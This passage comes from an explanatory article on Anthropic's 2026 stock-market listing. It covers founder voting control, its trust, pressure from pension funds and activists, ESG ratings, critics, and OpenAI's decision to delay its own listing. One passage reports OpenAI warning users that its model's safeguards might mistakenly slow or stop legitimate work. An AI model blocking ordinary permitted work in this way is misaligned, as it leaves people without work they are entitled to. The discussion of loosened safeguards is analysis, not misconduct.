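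Founder control of this kind deters few investors. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. That may be because founders of the most promising companies can insist on keeping control, but the returns give investors little financial reason to refuse such shares.

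The seven founders can also keep control while giving away most of their wealth. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and by Lichtenberg's figures the seven together own roughly 10 per cent of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holding. Together they would then own about 2 per cent of the company but still have 50.1 per cent of the vote.

In Broccardo and colleagues' model, this should make the founders more willing to pay for safety. In the earlier example of a $10 billion safety measure, founders who owned 10 per cent would approve it only if they gave other people's welfare a weight above about 0.05. If they own 2 per cent, the weight only has to be above about 0.01. But the calculation assumes they stop caring about the value of shares they have given away, and they may care a good deal if the money is meant for causes they support.

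The trust is the part of the company's structure meant to protect its mission. It chooses four of the seven directors, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. At the time of the filing, the trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks this group looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

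Anthropic's founders can abolish the trust only if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them, NPR reports. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more testing. Other shareholders might then have a rare chance to influence safety with their votes, though Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting founders and employees overrule the trust without them.

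Public shareholders would gain influence if enough founders left or if the founders couldn't agree. The founders' special share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use the share, it follows the public shareholders' vote.

### Pressure without a vote

Investors can still put pressure on Anthropic through its share price. According to NPR, the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, or about $44 million each on average, and each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. If Anthropic delayed a model and its shares fell by 5 per cent, the average employee would lose about $2.2 million and each founder about $1 billion.

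Employees owned shares before the listing, so they already had a reason to worry about the company's value. But a listed company's shares are repriced throughout the trading day, rather than every few months as in a private company, so employees can see how investors react to each decision.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should ask whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but it had an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it rented extra computing power at short notice. It has also signed contracts and leases worth about $895 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, nearly all for computing.

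However, Anthropic held $131 billion in cash before the listing, according to Mowshowitz, so it can afford to delay a model for some months, even if it can't afford to stop growing for years. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and added: "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." The promise doesn't specify a date, a test or an outside judge.

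### Requests to wait

The most persistent campaigner was SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to trade unions. In September it asked Anthropic to delay the listing over safety concerns, as Investing.com reported in *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. It then turned to the banks organising the sale, publishing a letter on 21 October that urged Goldman Sachs to postpone it and sending similar requests to JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley. On 10 November it urged prospective investors to be cautious.

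Writing to the banks made some sense, because a bank can refuse to sell shares while most pension funds can only refuse to buy them. But 22 banks were sharing the work, so a bank that withdrew would have lost its fee and left the sale to the other 21. Even a total fee of 1 per cent would have been about $813 million. SOC had also campaigned over the governance and disclosures of Elon Musk's SpaceX before its listing, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, and SpaceX went public anyway.

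In mid-October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, similarly asked Anthropic to pause the listing until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) notes that Amodei had himself called for the industry to slow down. Levine also made a financial argument, warning that a catastrophic accident after the listing could severely damage the share price, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026).

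Levine oversees pension funds worth $330 billion, but they had little leverage over Anthropic. The Chinese news service Wallstreetcn, citing CNBC, reported that their existing exposure to the company was less than $10 million. The funds could have threatened not to buy shares in the IPO. If they had planned to invest 1 per cent of their assets, or $3.3 billion, they could have bought about 4 per cent of the shares on sale. Investors had placed nearly $500 billion of orders, so others would easily have bought those shares instead.

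On 2 November Levine repeated his warning and criticised shareholders' weak rights, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). These two concerns may conflict, because stronger rights would help investors who want more safety only if they could win a vote. AI resolutions at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 7.6 per cent support in 2026. At Anthropic, one vote per share might have given more power to investors who wanted faster growth.

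### Ratings and researchers

The day before the listing, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO* that Anthropic had a "high risk" ESG label. A fund that avoids companies with such labels might not have bought the shares. But the label was probably as hard for Anthropic to act on as the MSCI downgrades that Berg, Heeb and Kölbel studied, which barely changed companies' conduct.

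In June, PitchBook gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance on a scorecard for the coming IPO. It expected to revise the score to between 5.5 and 8.5 once the filing appeared, the widest range of any item. Its main questions were whether the founders would have control and whether the trust would keep its status. At least some analysts thus considered the company's structure, but an investor who prefers clear rules about control doesn't necessarily want more safety testing.

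In the most detailed assessment, from the University of Oxford, Caldecott and Jakob Thomä compared Anthropic with 45 "Silicon Boundaries", thresholds beyond which AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. The boundaries fall into nine categories, including political stability, mental health and the environment. Anthropic's business directly touches 20 of the boundaries. The company's record may ease the pressure on society on four of these, may add to it on eight, and is mixed on the other eight.

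Caldecott and Thomä credit Anthropic for its safeguards against help with biological and chemical weapons, its published accounts of incidents, and a fund of its own shares that could support workers who lose their jobs to AI, if the fund pays out. They also credit it for letting two of its outside evaluators publish findings without its approval, although it can require them to remove some details. They weigh these against its continuous release of new models, AI agents that displace workers, and economic power concentrated in a few firms.

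The count of eight harmful effects and four beneficial ones doesn't show that Anthropic does more harm than good, because it includes only the direction of each effect. Blocking help with a biological weapon could matter more than several harmful effects combined. The count is also a poor measure of how carefully Anthropic trains and tests its models, because many of the boundaries concern what happens after a model's release.

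Caldecott and Thomä made one request in the Oxford analysis that was specific enough to check. They found no figures for Anthropic's energy use, emissions or water use, and want investors to press the company to publish them. The emissions could be large. A proposed permit for a power plant in West Virginia, reportedly for Anthropic's use, would allow about 11 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. That is roughly twice what the building materials company Martin Marietta emitted in 2021, though the plant may emit less than the permit allows.

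### Critics outside the market

Opposition peaked on 18 November. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, reported accusations that Anthropic had retreated on its promises about regulation. The same day, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also cited its dropped commitment to pause.

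*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing. One of them, the researcher Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the company of "gambling with our lives".

Anthropic replied to its critics in general terms, without offering new concessions. After Coxon's resignation, it claimed to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, and pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities. In November, a spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and wanted to get AI companies to compete on safety.

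### What changed

Anthropic went ahead with the sale and announced on 18 November that it had priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion (Anthropic, 2026). About $79.4 billion of this went to the company, before fees, and the rest to existing shareholders. The company raised another $26 billion in a separate private sale.

| Date in 2026 | Request | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
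| September | SOC asked Anthropic to delay the listing | Anthropic published its filing on 26 October |
| Mid-October | Levine asked Anthropic to pause until it had resolved safety and governance concerns | Anthropic contacted Levine, then published its filing |
| From 21 October | SOC asked banks to postpone the sale | Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led it |
| 2 November | Levine objected to weak shareholder rights | The founders kept 50.1% of the general vote |
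| 10 November | SOC urged investors to be cautious | Orders far exceeded the shares on sale |

24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) reported on 16 October that Anthropic had opened a line of communication with Levine, but there had been no outcome so far. Rijo found that the amendment of 2 November left the governance structure essentially unchanged.

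On 15 October, the week of Levine's letter, Anthropic announced that it would give the nonprofit evaluator METR the same access to its systems that an employee has. The timing could make this improvement in practice look like a success for investors. This access belongs on the third rung of the ladder of change because it requires staff time and lets outsiders see what the company would otherwise keep private.

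However, the dates make Levine an unlikely cause. In September, Amodei had already proposed putting outside auditors inside the leading labs, and JRJ describes METR's access as the first step in that plan. Anthropic would also have needed more than a few days to arrange the access. SOC's September letter and Coxon's resignation may have added to the pressure, but there is no evidence that either persuaded Anthropic to do something it had not already intended to do.

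Anthropic also changed its safeguards in a way that suited customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported on 2 September that the safeguards on Anthropic's new models would intervene 85 per cent less often on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60 per cent less often on cybersecurity. Anthropic may have improved its safeguards so that they stopped fewer harmless requests, in which case safety need not have suffered. It may also have accepted more risk to please customers before its IPO. Distinguishing between these explanations would require figures for how many dangerous requests the safeguards still caught.

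### Why a full order book proves little

It is tempting to conclude that investors didn't care about safety, since so many ignored the warnings. A supporter of Anthropic could reach the opposite conclusion, that they were rewarding a careful lab. The orders are compatible with both. We can write the highest price an investor would pay for a share as

Highest price = G − p × L + v

G is what the share is worth if nothing goes badly wrong, p is the chance of a serious accident, L is how much value the share would lose, and v is anything extra the investor would pay to own a company that shares their values. Three imaginary investors can reach the same answer in different ways:

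| Investor | G | p × L | v | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores safety | $90 | $0 | $0 | $90 |
| Fears an accident | $100 | 10% × $100 = $10 | $0 | $90 |
| Likes owning a careful lab | $85 | $0 | $5 | $90 |

All three types of investor order shares at $83, so the order book would look the same if it contained only one type. Anthropic's revenue had grown so fast that the shares could have looked cheap even after a large deduction for risk. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less because of the company's legal duty to the public. They may have, but nobody can observe the price Anthropic would have got without that duty.

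Anthropic's share price after the listing is also inconclusive evidence of how investors treated safety. Nolan reports that the company was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. Investors were selling AI shares generally that month, so the fall may have had nothing to do with safety.

Researchers can do better now that the shares trade every day. They could look at days with unexpected news about safety and calculate

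Abnormal return = Anthropic's return − β × return on other AI shares

where β measures how strongly Anthropic's shares usually move with the others. If β is 1.2 and other AI shares fall by 2 per cent on a day when Anthropic's fall by 5 per cent, the abnormal return is −2.6 per cent. A single day would prove little. A delayed release is also hard to interpret, because it might tell investors that Anthropic is careful or that the model doesn't work. News of a stronger safeguard with no delay would be a cleaner test.

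Some weaker evidence comes from before the listing. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, reports that AI shares around the world fell on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei called for slower development. Investors feared that a slowdown would hurt companies across the sector. The analyst Gil Luria doubted that investors would hold such calls against Anthropic and OpenAI, because neither was offering to give up its IPO, its computing power or its next models. If Luria is right, investors could tolerate talk of a slowdown mainly because they didn't expect much of one.

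### OpenAI's reasons for waiting

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, postponed its listing to at least 2027. It had filed preliminary paperwork in June, shortly after Anthropic. But on 12 September, the day Amodei published his call for a slowdown, *Fortune* published an interview in which Sam Altman called an IPO at that time "ill-advised". Altman cited safety concerns, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings*.

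This explanation is plausible. A private company has no daily share price to protect, so its leaders may find it easier to hold back a model. OpenAI had also shown some willingness to inconvenience customers. Axios reported in early September that OpenAI had warned users of its new model, Astra, that safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work.

Other explanations for the delay fit at least as well. Axios reported on 2 September, ten days before the interview, that OpenAI was at an earlier stage of the IPO process than Anthropic, so part of the delay seems to predate Altman's explanation.

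OpenAI was also in talks to raise private funds at a valuation of at least $1.2 trillion, according to media reports that Hürriyet Daily News cites. Private funding would let it pay for its growth without publishing detailed accounts, which made it easier to delay listing. But access to money can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had plenty of cash and listed anyway.

Because delaying the IPO cost OpenAI little, the delay is also weak evidence that the company is careful about safety. A careless lab with willing private investors could postpone its IPO just as easily and receive the same praise. Postponing a model would have been stronger evidence, since OpenAI would have lost sales whether or not its shares were listed. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself, but his decision about the IPO did not commit OpenAI to train or release anything more slowly.

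Staying private would not free OpenAI from investors' demands either. In 2025, when OpenAI had no public shareholders, SoftBank made as much as $20 billion in funding conditional on changes to the company's structure. A new private backer could also set conditions, and outsiders would probably learn less about them than they learned from Anthropic's filing.

OpenAI could make Altman's explanation easier to test by publishing a list of the safety work it wants to finish before going public. If it then waited to go public until outside evaluators had confirmed the work was done, even though investors were ready to buy sooner, safety would be a much more convincing reason for the delay.
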